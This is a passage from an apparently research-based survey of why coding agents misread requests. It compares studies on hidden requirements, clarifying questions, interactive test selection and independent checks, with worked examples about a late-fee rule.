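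The researchers had GPT-5.4 compare each request with the project and the accepted code to identify requirements the request had left unstated. It found an average of 4.53 per task, which two of the researchers reviewed. One request was a complaint that the program removed spaces when it imported tab-separated files. The unstated requirement was that the fix should not affect comma-separated files.

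Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then read the record of each failed run and assigned the failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. Its answers matched the consensus of human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases. Depending on the agent and model, failures to understand the requirements accounted for 24.5–46.0% of runs, planning failures for 5.5–17.8% and coding failures for 7.4–37.4%.

These are percentages of all runs, including the successful ones, so the same errors make up a larger share of failed runs. The table shows the difference for two agents that used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

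| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 40.5% | 39.3% |
| Requirement failures, as a share of all runs | 26.4% | 40.5% |
| Requirement failures, as a share of failed runs | 44% | 67% |
| Coding failures, as a share of all runs | 23.9% | 7.4% |
| Coding failures, as a share of failed runs | 40% | 12% |

The two agents succeeded about equally often but appear to have failed for different reasons. The software around a model may affect how well the model understands a request. It may also affect how much of that understanding the model writes down, and the judging model can assess only what is written. Results for a third agent, OpenCode, give some reason to suspect this. The judging model credited OpenCode with identifying only 43.8% of the places where the code needed editing, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code, yet OpenCode completed slightly more tasks (33.0% against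 32.8%).

Assigning each failed run to the earliest stage that went wrong also raises the share of requirement failures. If an agent overlooks a requirement and then writes a bug, the run counts only as a requirement failure, so the figures for coding errors are minimums. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) applies a similar rule to 263 failures but also records later problems with validation and repair as secondary labels.

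Some of the unstated requirements also probably didn't reflect anyone's intent. The researchers derived them from the accepted code, and some concern naming conventions or code structure. A person who reports missing spaces may be happy with several solutions, including some that the project's developers did not choose. An agent that picks one of these has misread the request only if we treat the accepted code as the definition of what the person wanted. Zhou and colleagues show that agents often miss details that matter to the finished project, but their figures probably overstate how often the person asking would feel misunderstood.

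### Requests with details removed

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) created misreadings deliberately. They wrote out the full requirements for 49 short Python exercises from HumanEval+, a public collection, then deleted some of those requirements. For example, one exercise asks for the unique values in a list, sorted in ascending order. The shortened version is only "Return the unique elements in a list." A stated test checks the requirements that remain in the shortened request, and hidden tests check the deleted ones.

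Their measure is the intent violation rate. For a single exercise, it is

intent violation rate = (solutions that pass the stated test but fail a hidden test) / (solutions that pass the stated test).

If five solutions to an exercise pass the stated test and two of them fail a hidden test, that exercise's rate is 0.4. The overall rate is the average across exercises where at least one solution passed the stated test.

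Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, both since superseded, each wrote five solutions to every exercise. Sonnet's solutions passed the stated test 94.3% of the time and had an intent violation rate of 54.5%. GPT-4.1's solutions passed 92.7% of the time and had an intent violation rate of 63.5%. The samples are too small to say that one model violated intent less often than the other, since the 95% confidence intervals for the violation rates overlap (40.4% to 68.1% for Sonnet and 50.0% to 76.5% for GPT-4.1).

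The violation rate for a single exercise was nearly always 0 or 1. In 25 of the 47 exercises that counted for Sonnet, all its passing solutions violated the hidden requirements, and in 20 none did. If each solution had an independent 54.5% chance of a violation, only about three exercises would have produced five identical outcomes. The model probably chooses the most natural reading of a request every time. That reading either meets the hidden requirements or doesn't, so five attempts provide little more information than one.

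Two exercises had the same hidden requirement, that the output be in ascending order. One asked for unique values, and every solution that otherwise passed failed the hidden test for order. The other asked for the prime factors of a number, and every solution gave them in ascending order. The models didn't need to guess the requirement there, because the usual method finds the smallest factors first.

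This consistency makes it harder to discover an ambiguity by running an agent several times and looking for differences. A second model may not help much either, since GPT-4.1 also failed every time on all 25 exercises where Sonnet always failed.

That overlap could also mean that the hidden requirements were impossible to guess, and some were. One shortened exercise asks only for a sorted copy of a list. The hidden rule is to sort in ascending order if the sum of the first and last numbers is odd, and in descending order if the sum is even.

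Another exercise, HumanEval/161, appears to contradict its own hidden test. The request is to swap the case of each letter and leave other characters unchanged. The hidden test expects "1234" to become "4321", because the full exercise includes an instruction to reverse any text that contains no letters. A program that returns "1234" follows the request, but the benchmark counts it as violating the developer's intent.

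Haing and colleagues checked that a reference solution passed all the hidden tests. This shows that a program can meet the requirements, but not that anyone could infer them from the shortened request. Removing the two exercises just described would lower Sonnet's rate only to 52.4%. But the same method produced the other exercises, so they may have similar problems.

*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, proposes that such benchmarks should be allowed to hide the test cases but not the requirements. *TestJack* (2026), which describes a method for auditing coding benchmarks, adds that what a request implies depends on the reader's background knowledge. A program can therefore satisfy the request its author saw and still fail a test for behaviour that only the benchmark's makers knew about.

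People often leave out important requirements and are unhappy with the result, but they don't leave them out at random. Someone who wants a list sorted might well forget to say so, but would almost certainly mention it if they wanted the direction to depend on the sum of two numbers. The intent violation rate is therefore some evidence of the harm done by leaving details out, but it probably exaggerates how often agents guess wrongly on real requests.

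It is also unclear whether the prompt included the stated test. Haing and colleagues write that it did, but the template in their appendix contains only the task and some formatting instructions. This would hardly matter for the exercise on unique values, because the stated test used a list that was already in order.

### Copying a working program

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecFirst*, found more execution errors than specification errors. They gave agents the documentation for a command-line program and a copy they could run but not inspect, and asked them to write a new program that behaved the same way. They used 200 real programs and checked the agents' versions with hidden tests.

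They compared two setups. In the first, a single agent explored the original program and wrote the new one. In the second, one agent explored the program and wrote a specification, and another agent used that specification to write the code. For GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested, the second setup raised the average share of tests passed from 59.02% to 65.14%, but it cost more than twice as much.

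The researchers then took a random sample of 50 test failures and looked for the cause of each.

| Cause of the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The code departed from a correct specification | 52% |
| The specification was too imprecise | 26% |
| The specification left out the behaviour | 10% |
| The specification was wrong | 4% |
| The test environment caused the failure | 8% |

The 4% figure understates specification errors because it covers only the two cases in which the specification contained a false statement. Another 18 failures came from specifications that were incomplete or vague. For example, a specification might require an error for invalid input without giving the error code, so the coding agent has to guess. The missing start date in the late-fee request is the same kind of problem. Altogether, the specification was at fault in 20 cases and the code in 26, a difference that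 could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

Some of the 26 coding failures may also be misreadings. The researchers examined the failed test, the specification and the code, but not the second agent's reasoning. If that agent misread a correct specification, the result would look the same as a bug.

In other failures, the agent understands the request at first but later forgets part of it, which Reason would call a lapse. In one run without a separate specification, GPT-5.5 listed all the groups of functions in a program for filling in text templates. It never mentioned six of those groups again, and the finished program failed 126 tests as a result.

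The experiment also made the task easier to understand than usual. An agent could settle most doubts by running the original program, a check that isn't available when it has to work out what a person intended. The researchers counted failures only after one agent had spent a whole phase working out what the program did, which should have removed many misunderstandings.

Even so, agents didn't always check when they could. In the single-agent version, no run reached the 1,000-step limit. The median run lasted between 22 and 177 steps, depending on the model, and the agents stopped because they judged the work finished.

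### Evidence from newer models

Two studies from late 2026 include models released that September. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the claims in agents' reasoning. They gave four models with visible reasoning, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 100 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. They used GPT-5.6-Luna to extract 76,537 checkable claims and compare them with the task description, the original code and the documentation.

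The agents were wrong in 5.5% of their claims about the requirements, 13.5% of their claims about the existing code, and 14.7% of their claims about how a proposed fix would work. Wang and colleagues attribute the low figure for requirements to the benchmark's task descriptions, which describe the expected behaviour in detail.

Most false claims do no damage, so the researchers also traced the defects in 188 failed attempts back to the false claims behind them. They found 182 such claims, of which 61, or about a third, were about the requirements. By the error rates above, only about 16% of all false claims are about the requirements, so these were roughly twice as common among the claims that led to defects as among false claims in general.

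A plausible reason is that agents find and correct many other mistakes by running the code. One agent wrongly assumed that a software library treats version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, then changed its mind when its own check failed. Running the code seldom exposes a mistaken belief about the requirements. In another task, an agent had to stop ordinary users of a forum from creating certain reserved tags. In its reasoning, it wondered whether capital letters mattered, then wrote "Probably exact." But the forum software converts every tag to lower case, so a user could type "LOCKED" and create the reserved tag "locked". When the researchers pointed out the mistake, the agent fixed it, but the test results did not improve because no test covered that case.

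In a sample the researchers checked by hand, two thirds of the false claims about requirements were about scope. In these errors, the agent understood what a rule required but applied it to too many cases or too few. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of large software changes, shows a similar pattern. Among failures to understand the requirements, misjudged scope was the largest or joint-largest category for 27 of the 28 agents tested.

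*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received 20 requests in a row and built each change on the code it had already written. A language model classified the causes of 4,787 failed requests. For nine of the ten models, the most common cause was that the agent broke something the request had not mentioned. Other causes included leaving part of the request undone, writing faulty logic and adding code that the program never reached. No person checked these labels, and the researchers describe them as indicative.

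An agent that breaks existing behaviour has usually made an execution error, because it did not mean to do so and would recognize the result as a fault. Preserving that behaviour is still part of what the user intends, though hardly anyone writes it in the request. If the agent deliberately changes an old feature because it wrongly thinks the request calls for it, it has misread the request.

The written requests in this study were unusually complete. A model wrote each one from the hidden tests, and others revised it until models from three different families agreed that it matched the tests. The agents therefore had few important gaps to fill, which probably reduced misreadings. Cuadron and Gupta note that they measured success on fixed tests, not whether the work matched a user's intent.

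### Why the figures disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from how much of the intent the agent could find out. Suppose that a share *u* of requests leave out something important, and that the agent fills such a gap wrongly with probability *g*. Suppose also that it misreads a complete request with probability *c*. The overall rate of misreadings is then

*ug* + (1 − *u*)*c*.

Haing and colleagues removed requirements from every request, so *u* was 1 and they measured only *g*. Cuadron and Gupta tried to bring *u* close to zero, so they measured mainly *c*. Zhou and colleagues studied accepted changes that began as ordinary bug reports and feature requests, which leave many details open. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the documentation had many gaps, but agents could use the original program to fill them correctly, which lowered *g*.

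The results also depend on how researchers counted errors. Attributing each failure to its earliest mistake raises the count of requirement failures, and relying on complaints leaves out errors nobody noticed. Counting failed tests may give a lot of weight to a single fault that makes many tests fail. The percentages have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless.

None of these studies measured *u*, *g* and *c* together for ordinary users, but their results and one assumption allow a rough calculation. Cuadron and Gupta report that agents completed about 95% of requests when handling them one at a time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of the failures were misreadings. Then *c* would be 1%, and 4% of requests would fail for other reasons. The agents' own tests had already missed all these failures. The table shows how the rate of misreadings would change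 as requests became less complete.

| Requests with an important gap (*u*) | Misreadings if *g* = 0.5 | Misreadings if *g* = 0.1 | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 1.9% | 4% |
| 50% | 25.5% | 5.5% | 4% |

A *g* of 0.5 is close to the intent violation rates above and is probably too high for real requests. With that value, misreadings would outnumber other failures once about 6% of requests had an important gap. If the agent guessed wrongly only a tenth of the time, about a third of requests would need to have one. The same agent may therefore produce mostly bugs for someone who writes detailed requests and mostly misreadings for a colleague who leaves more out.

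## Finding and settling ambiguities before the work starts

A person and an agent can fill the gaps in a request before the agent writes any code, and these gaps seem to be common. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, examined 100 recorded sessions with agents and found that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project. For most of the rest, it would have had to ask the user.

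### The procedure

Settling the ambiguities in a request takes five steps, shown here for the late fee.

1. List the open choices. The agent reads the request and the existing project without editing anything, then lists the decisions that neither of them settles. For the late fee, these include the start date, partly paid invoices and whether the fee repeats.
2. Find a discriminating input for each choice. For the start date, 10 April will do. If two readings give the same result on every input, the agent can choose between them alone.
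3. Ask about that input. "Does this customer owe a fee on 10 April?" is easier to answer than "How should the system define the late period?"
4. Confirm the reading with a few more examples, especially at the edges of the rule.
5. Record the answers where the coding agent, its tests and any later agent will use them.

*Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, from UT Austin teaching slides, gives a prompt for finding ambiguities. It has the agent read the code, its tests and the software that depends on it, then return a table with a row for each kind of normal, borderline and invalid input. Each row gives a possible result and the risks of choosing it. The prompt tells the agent to mark each policy choice for a person's approval rather than make the choice itself.

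The fourth step is to restate the request in a way that fits only one reading, rather than just repeat the owner's words. For example, "This customer owes nothing on 10 April and $20 on 1 May" gives an owner who disagrees something specific to object to.

### Comparing several programs

Comparing several programs written from the same request can partly automate the first two steps, because any input for which their outputs differ shows what to ask about.

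*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) checks whether a request is ambiguous by comparing several programs written for it. A language model first writes a few test inputs, and a simpler program produces many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The model then writes several programs for the request, and the system runs all of them on all the inputs. If the outputs are identical, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs and gives the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user. The system adds the answers to the request before the model writes the final program.

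In one example, the request was to sort a list of elements. A rival tool that questions users about every request asked five questions, including which programming language to use, although the request already made clear it was Python. ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending.

Mu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 427 short Python problems. It flagged 140 as ambiguous and produced an average of 2.85 questions for each. Ten people answered them, and the share of correct programs rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see test cases with the expected outputs, so they probably answered more accurately than an owner who has to work out each answer.

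*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) supports the idea behind the method. It found that ambiguous requirements increased variation both between models and between repeated outputs of the same model. It recommends clarifying the requirements whenever the programs behave very differently.

### When every program makes the same choice

Agreement between programs means little if the model strongly prefers one reading. Suppose a share *s* of a model's programs follow its preferred reading and the rest follow one other reading. If the programs are independent and free of bugs, the chance that *n* of them all agree is

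*s*ⁿ + (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

| Share following the preferred reading | Chance that 5 programs agree | Chance that 20 programs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | Less than 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Sampling therefore works well when the model has no strong preference and poorly when it has one, whether or not that preference matches the owner's. The all-or-nothing results of the *DevIntent* experiment suggest that strong preferences are common.

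Comparing programs written by several models may not reveal an ambiguity, because the models may all resolve it the same way. In an exercise described by UT Austin, six agents running on four models built a rate limiter, a component that controls how often clients may use a service. Each client has a supply of tokens that refills over time, and each request uses some. The instructions didn't define what should happen to a request that uses zero tokens. All six programs accepted it, although the intended behaviour was to reject it.

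The instructions also left open what to do with a request for ten tokens when the balance can never exceed five. Five programs gave the client a wait time before retrying, although the request could never succeed. The only warning was that the sixth program behaved differently, and a majority vote would have discarded its result. This was a single classroom exercise, so it does not show how common the problem is.

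### Filtering out needless questions

Comparing programs also raises false alarms, because two programs may differ only because one has a bug. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, tackled both problems by starting with questions instead of programs. Their system has a model list as many questions as it can, with two plausible answers to each. It stops after two rounds in a row produce nothing new, or when it reaches a set limit. Each question then has to pass three filters, which would treat the late-fee request as follows:

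- The question must concern what the program should do. "What should the new function be called?" fails.
- The request must not already answer it. "What percentage is the fee?" fails, and the model has to quote the words "2%" as its reason for dropping the question.
- The answer must change the program's behaviour. For "Do the 30 days start on the issue date or the due date?", the model writes three programs for each answer and the system runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs for that answer produce it, so a bug in one program does little harm. On 10 April one group charges $20 and the other charges nothing, so the question passes.

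The system then asks the remaining questions one at a time, and checks after each reply whether the others still need an answer. If the owner chooses the due date, for example, the system doesn't need to ask whether an invoice issued on 1 March incurs a fee on 31 March or 1 April.

This design avoids part of the sampling problem. The system prompts the model to write programs for both answers, so it gets programs for a reading the model would never have chosen by itself. But the model still has to generate the question.

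Fang and colleagues tested the system on *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which several of the same researchers had built. Annotators deleted details from clear programming tasks to make 419 ambiguous ones and wrote a key question and answer for each missing detail. Another 80 tasks had nothing missing. Each method could ask up to five questions per task. The table gives averages across four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

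| Method | Questions that matched a missing detail | Missing details that the questions covered |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 42% | 19% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

CONTRA asked far fewer needless questions than ClarifyGPT and found more of the gaps, but it still missed 62% of them. The filters also discard some good questions. In a test with GPT-5-mini, removing the third filter raised coverage from 35% to 39% but lowered the share of useful questions from 36% to 28%. The extra coverage may justify the less useful questions when a misreading would have serious consequences.

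The scores may underrate every method somewhat, because a question that doesn't match a deleted detail counts as needless, even if a real user would have welcomed it. The tasks are also easy to run and compare, but Mu and colleagues warn that comparing outputs doesn't suit programs that take images or files as input, or that return no value. CONTRA's third filter probably has similar limits.

### Accepting and rejecting examples

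TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and two American universities, has users judge proposed tests instead of answering questions in words. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works. A model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, and the system runs every test on every program. For each test *t*, it counts the programs that pass, *G*⁺, and those that fail, *G*⁻. It then scores the test by how evenly it divides them:

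score(*t*) = min(*G*⁺, *G*⁻) / max(*G*⁺, *G*⁻).

Suppose six of ten late-fee programs count from the issue date and four from the due date. Six programs pass the test "10 April: $20" and four fail it, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67. All ten pass the test "20 March: $0", so it scores 0. The system therefore shows the owner the April test first. It removes the six programs that pass the test if the owner rejects it, or the other four if the owner accepts it. The owner can also reply that the case is undefined, which removes nothing. At the end, the owner has a ranked list of the remaining programs and a set of approved tests.

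Fakhoury and colleagues tried this with 15 programmers and three small Python tasks. For each task, the participants had to find the one correct program among five suggestions, or conclude that none was correct. Each participant used a different version of the assistant for each task.

| Version | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Five suggestions and no tests | 40% | 328 seconds |
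| Participants accept or reject two tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Participants supply the expected outputs for two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

The improvement from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time are not. Participants also reported less mental effort with either kind of test.

The study shows that a few good tests help people choose between programs. It is weaker evidence that tests help people express what they want, because the researchers wrote the task descriptions and the participants could not change them. The researchers also chose tests that would each eliminate one or two wrong suggestions, which an everyday tool can't guarantee. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes the participants as professional developers, but the original study, which Lahiri co-authored, lists six people from industry and nine from academia.

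A wrong reply removes every correct program. In one task, participants had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from zero. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed answer 0 correctly accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer, half incorrectly wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might not have noticed if the proposed answer had been wrong.

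For this reason, it may be safer to show the owner two possible results without saying which the agent prefers. The table does this for a $1,000 invoice issued on 1 March and due on 31 March. Rows after the first assume that the 30 days start on the due date.

| Situation | One reading | Another reading | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing paid by 10 April | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Nothing paid by 30 April, the thirtieth day | $20 | $0 | $0 |
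| Customer pays $600 on 15 April and owes $400 on 10 May | $20, or 2% of the invoice | $8, or 2% of the balance | $8 |
| Nothing paid by 10 June | $40, with a fee every 30 days | $20, with one fee | $20 |
| Customer pays on 29 April and the money arrives on 2 May | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Nothing paid by 10 May, but the contract rules out late fees | $20 | $0 | $0 |

The readings give different results for each row, so each answer rules out a reading. The second row is easy to overlook because the readings differ on only one day. The last two rows come from knowledge of banks and contracts, so an agent is unlikely to list them unless it has looked at the payment records and the customer's file.

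### What questions achieve

Agents benefit from asking clarifying questions, but many don't ask unless told to. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to remove important details from 500 reports of real software problems. Agents attempted the shortened report alone, the shortened report with a simulated user they could question, and the original report. They hardly ever asked questions without explicit instructions to do so. When they were required to ask, they solved up to 74% more problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the original reports.

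The agents also had trouble recognizing which reports had details missing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. Some questions wasted the user's time. Agents sometimes asked which files to edit, which they could have found out by searching the project, and Qwen 3 Coder often searched for the files even after the user had told it. Newer models have since replaced all the models in the study, and the shortened reports left out more than vague reports by real users typically do.

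*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from software projects that clients commissioned on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, paying at least $4,000 for each. GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements from the original conversations between clients and freelancers, and two people with industry experience checked the tasks.

The coding agent starts with an incomplete request and some project files. It can question a simulated client, played by GPT-5.6 Luna, which has the full requirements. A supervisor, also played by Luna, checks every reply before the agent sees it. The agent decides when to stop asking questions, then builds the software without further help. A task counts as complete only if the software passes all its acceptance tests. The researchers ran two of the models under three conditions.

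| Tasks completed | No questions | Questions before coding | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 43 of the 69 percentage points (62%) that Luna lost through missing information. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that asked questions, completing 67% of the tasks.

The jump from 6% probably exaggerates how much asking questions would help in everyday work. The acceptance tests require the software to take its inputs and return its outputs in a particular way, which the agent often has to ask the client about. A human client might accept several ways.

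The agents also stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model.

### When the agent understood and still failed

Li and colleagues also checked what the agents had understood. After each conversation they started two separate runs from the same record. One wrote the software and the other answered questions about the requirements, so the questions could not give the coding run any hints. There were 512 requirements in all, each with its own question and tests. The published percentages give these approximate counts for the requirements that failed their tests:

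| Agent's answer about the failed requirement | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31 | 39 |
| Partly correct | 44 | 12 |
| Incorrect | 18 | 6 |
| Total | 93 | 57 |

Luna had correctly explained about a third of the requirements it failed to implement, and Astra about two thirds. Most failures on correctly explained requirements look like execution errors. In one task, Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if the historical data was malformed but return an empty result if there was no data. But its code converted the input to a list before checking it, which turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list, so the program reported no error.

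The counts are only a rough guide to the two kinds of error. The run that wrote the code may have understood a requirement differently from the run that answered the question. A partly correct answer is also hard to interpret, because an agent may leave a detail out of its explanation and still implement it, as Luna did in another task.

Models sometimes misread a requirement even after the client had fully explained it. The client completely explained 201 of the missing requirements to Luna, which later gave incorrect answers about 6 of them and only partly correct answers about 30. Across the nine models, 2.8–6.4% of the answers about fully explained requirements were incorrect. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build 480 software projects from vague descriptions. Agents that uncovered more of the hidden requirements did not always pass more tests, and the researchers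 concluded that the main difficulty was getting the answers into the finished code.

Even a client who knows all the requirements can give a wrong answer. The supervisor in SWE-Clar sent back 561 of 4,418 draft replies, and about 300 of those were wrong. A real client has no supervisor checking their replies, so agents in ordinary use will probably receive more wrong answers than they did in this experiment.

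### When to ask

Early answers usually help agents more than late ones. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a chosen point in the agent's work. On short tasks that required software tools, agents that never learned the missing goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. That chance rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through. These figures come from just 18 combinations of task and model.

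In Gulati and colleagues' results for repairs to real software, an answer about the goal that came nine tenths of the way through the task still raised the success rate from 46% to 71%. This contradicts the claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer.

In SWE-Clar, Li and colleagues also found that Luna completed 49% of the tasks when it asked all its questions before coding, 26% when it could ask throughout, and 6% when it asked nothing. They suspect that agents asking during the coding confused their earlier assumptions with the new answers. If an important question comes up during the work, the agent should still ask it, then check which parts of the code and tests depended on the old assumption.

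Without instructions to ask clarifying questions, models often ask them late or not at all. In 300 sessions run by Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently, but adding an instruction such as "List your open questions before you edit anything" to the request takes little effort.

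### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent has probability *p* of misreading some point, correcting the misreading later would take time *L*, and asking about it first takes time *C*. If the answer is sure to prevent the misreading, asking saves time on average when *pL* is greater than *C*. With a 10% chance of a misreading and four hours of rework, the expected loss is 24 minutes, so a five-minute question saves 19 minutes on average. The same question would save time at any probability above about 2%.

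Answers don't always prevent misreadings, however. If the agent still has the wrong reading with probability *e* after asking, the question pays when

(*p* − *e*)*L* > *C*.

SWE-Clar's figures for incorrect answers after a full explanation suggest an *e* of roughly 3% to 6%. At 3%, the question saves about 17 minutes of expected rework. At 6%, it saves just under 10, which is still more than the five minutes it takes. Above about 8%, the question would take more time than it saves.

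Careless approval raises *e*. If the owner accepts the agent's proposal without reading it four times out of ten, the original 10% falls only to 4%, even if every other answer is perfect. The remaining misreadings can also become harder to find, because the owner believes the point is settled and the agent will write tests that match the misreading. A long list of trivial questions encourages careless approval. At the rates in the CONTRA experiment, a user would answer about six of ClarifyGPT's questions for every one that matched a real gap, compared with about two of CONTRA's. At five minutes per question, that is 30 minutes with ClarifyGPT and 11 with CONTRA.

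Interruptions add to *C*. If the owner needs another 15 minutes to get back to other work, a single five-minute question takes 20 minutes and saves barely more than that. Four such questions in one message take 35 minutes and save up to 96. It is therefore better for the agent to collect its questions and continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answers.

Agents have also made some rework very quick. If an agent can redo a page layout in ten minutes without supervision, a 10% risk of a misreading adds one minute of rework on average, and the owner may as well look at the finished page. But *L* has to include any harm done before somebody notices the mistake. For the late fee, that could mean a month of wrong bills, refunds and apologies to customers. Asking is most useful when a misreading would be hard to see or hard to undo.

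### Written plans and specifications

Answers are easy to lose in a long conversation, so they need a permanent place. UT Austin recommends putting a short table of approved, labeled rules in the coding prompt. The agent writes one test for each rule and reports which test covers it, whether the test passed and how the rule affects other software. It also lists anything that contradicts a rule. In the rate-limiter example, the tests for all three rules passed, but code in another file still treated every rejected request as one that could succeed later, so the person in charge had only that conflict to consider.

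For the late fee, the first rule would be that the 30 days start on the due date, with 10 April as the example. Dating the rule would also help, since the owner may change the grace period later.

Many teams already have agents work from written specifications, using tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit. Lahiri notes that these specifications make it easier to trace code back to a requirement, but that they are informal, so a computer can't check the code against them. The failures that Chen and colleagues sampled show that even a correct specification doesn't guarantee correct code. Tests for individual rules can catch some of those failures, and Lahiri suggests starting with tests for the points where different agents would probably behave differently.

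None of these studies measured how well people find a wrong assumption in a long plan or specification. The nearest evidence is an example from Lahiri, a two-line formal specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. An automated check found the omission. If experts can miss a gap in two lines, an owner who skims a ten-page plan will probably miss some too. The plan should therefore begin with the few decisions that need approval, each with an example, and leave the routine details for later.

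A plan also can't include a requirement that neither the owner nor the agent has thought of. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks in which the simulated user didn't know some of the requirements but the agent could discover them from the project. Eight leading models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they received the full requirements, and planning first did not close the gap. In one example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so retrying those would charge the customers twice. An owner who doesn't know this can't mention it, however carefully the agent asks. An agent that reads the records first can show the owner one of those orders and ask what should happen to it.

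## Tests and reviewers that do not share the misreading

Asking careful questions at the start does not prevent some misreadings, because agents overlook gaps in the request and sometimes misunderstand the answers. To catch the rest, someone has to compare the finished work with expected results that the coding agent did not choose. This check is less effective the more likely the checker is to misread the request in the same way.

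### What makes a check independent

A check is more independent if its author is not the coding agent, works from the original request, and does not base the expected results on the code.

A colleague who writes the tests from the agent's plan will repeat any misreading in that plan. The tester needs the request in the owner's own words and any answers the owner gave later.

Rewriting a document in another form doesn't make the new version independent either. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used specifications in three languages. They write that "independence was syntactic only" because one person had written all three.

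The table compares four possible authors of the late-fee tests.

| Author of the tests | Works from | Main way to miss the wrong start date |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent | Its own reading and its code | It uses the same reading again |
| The same model in a new session, without the code | The original request | It prefers the same reading |
| A different model, without the code | The original request | Both models prefer the same reading |
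| The owner | The intent | The owner doesn't think of testing a date in April |

A new session helps most with bugs. The model can't copy a mistyped rate it has never seen, and it may account for a requirement that the first session missed. A new session helps less with an ambiguous request, because a model tends to interpret the request the same way every time, as the *DevIntent* experiment found.

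The owner is the only author in the table who knows the intent, but people also get expected results wrong, as some did in the TiCoder study.

Models can also draft the checks for a person to approve. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which up to four models write acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet. A person compares the drafts side by side, edits them and submits a final version. The paper reports no accuracy results. Differences between the drafts can reveal an ambiguity, as with comparing programs, but an assumption that all the models share is easy to miss.

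### Tests that describe one solution

Test authors who know the code often write tests that check for what it does instead of what the request calls for. Some of the clearest evidence of this comes from tests that people wrote.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task describes a problem, and the tests come from the change that the project's developers made to fix it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

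- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one case the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
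- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones its model often failed. About 82 of them were faulty, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't choose may include more.

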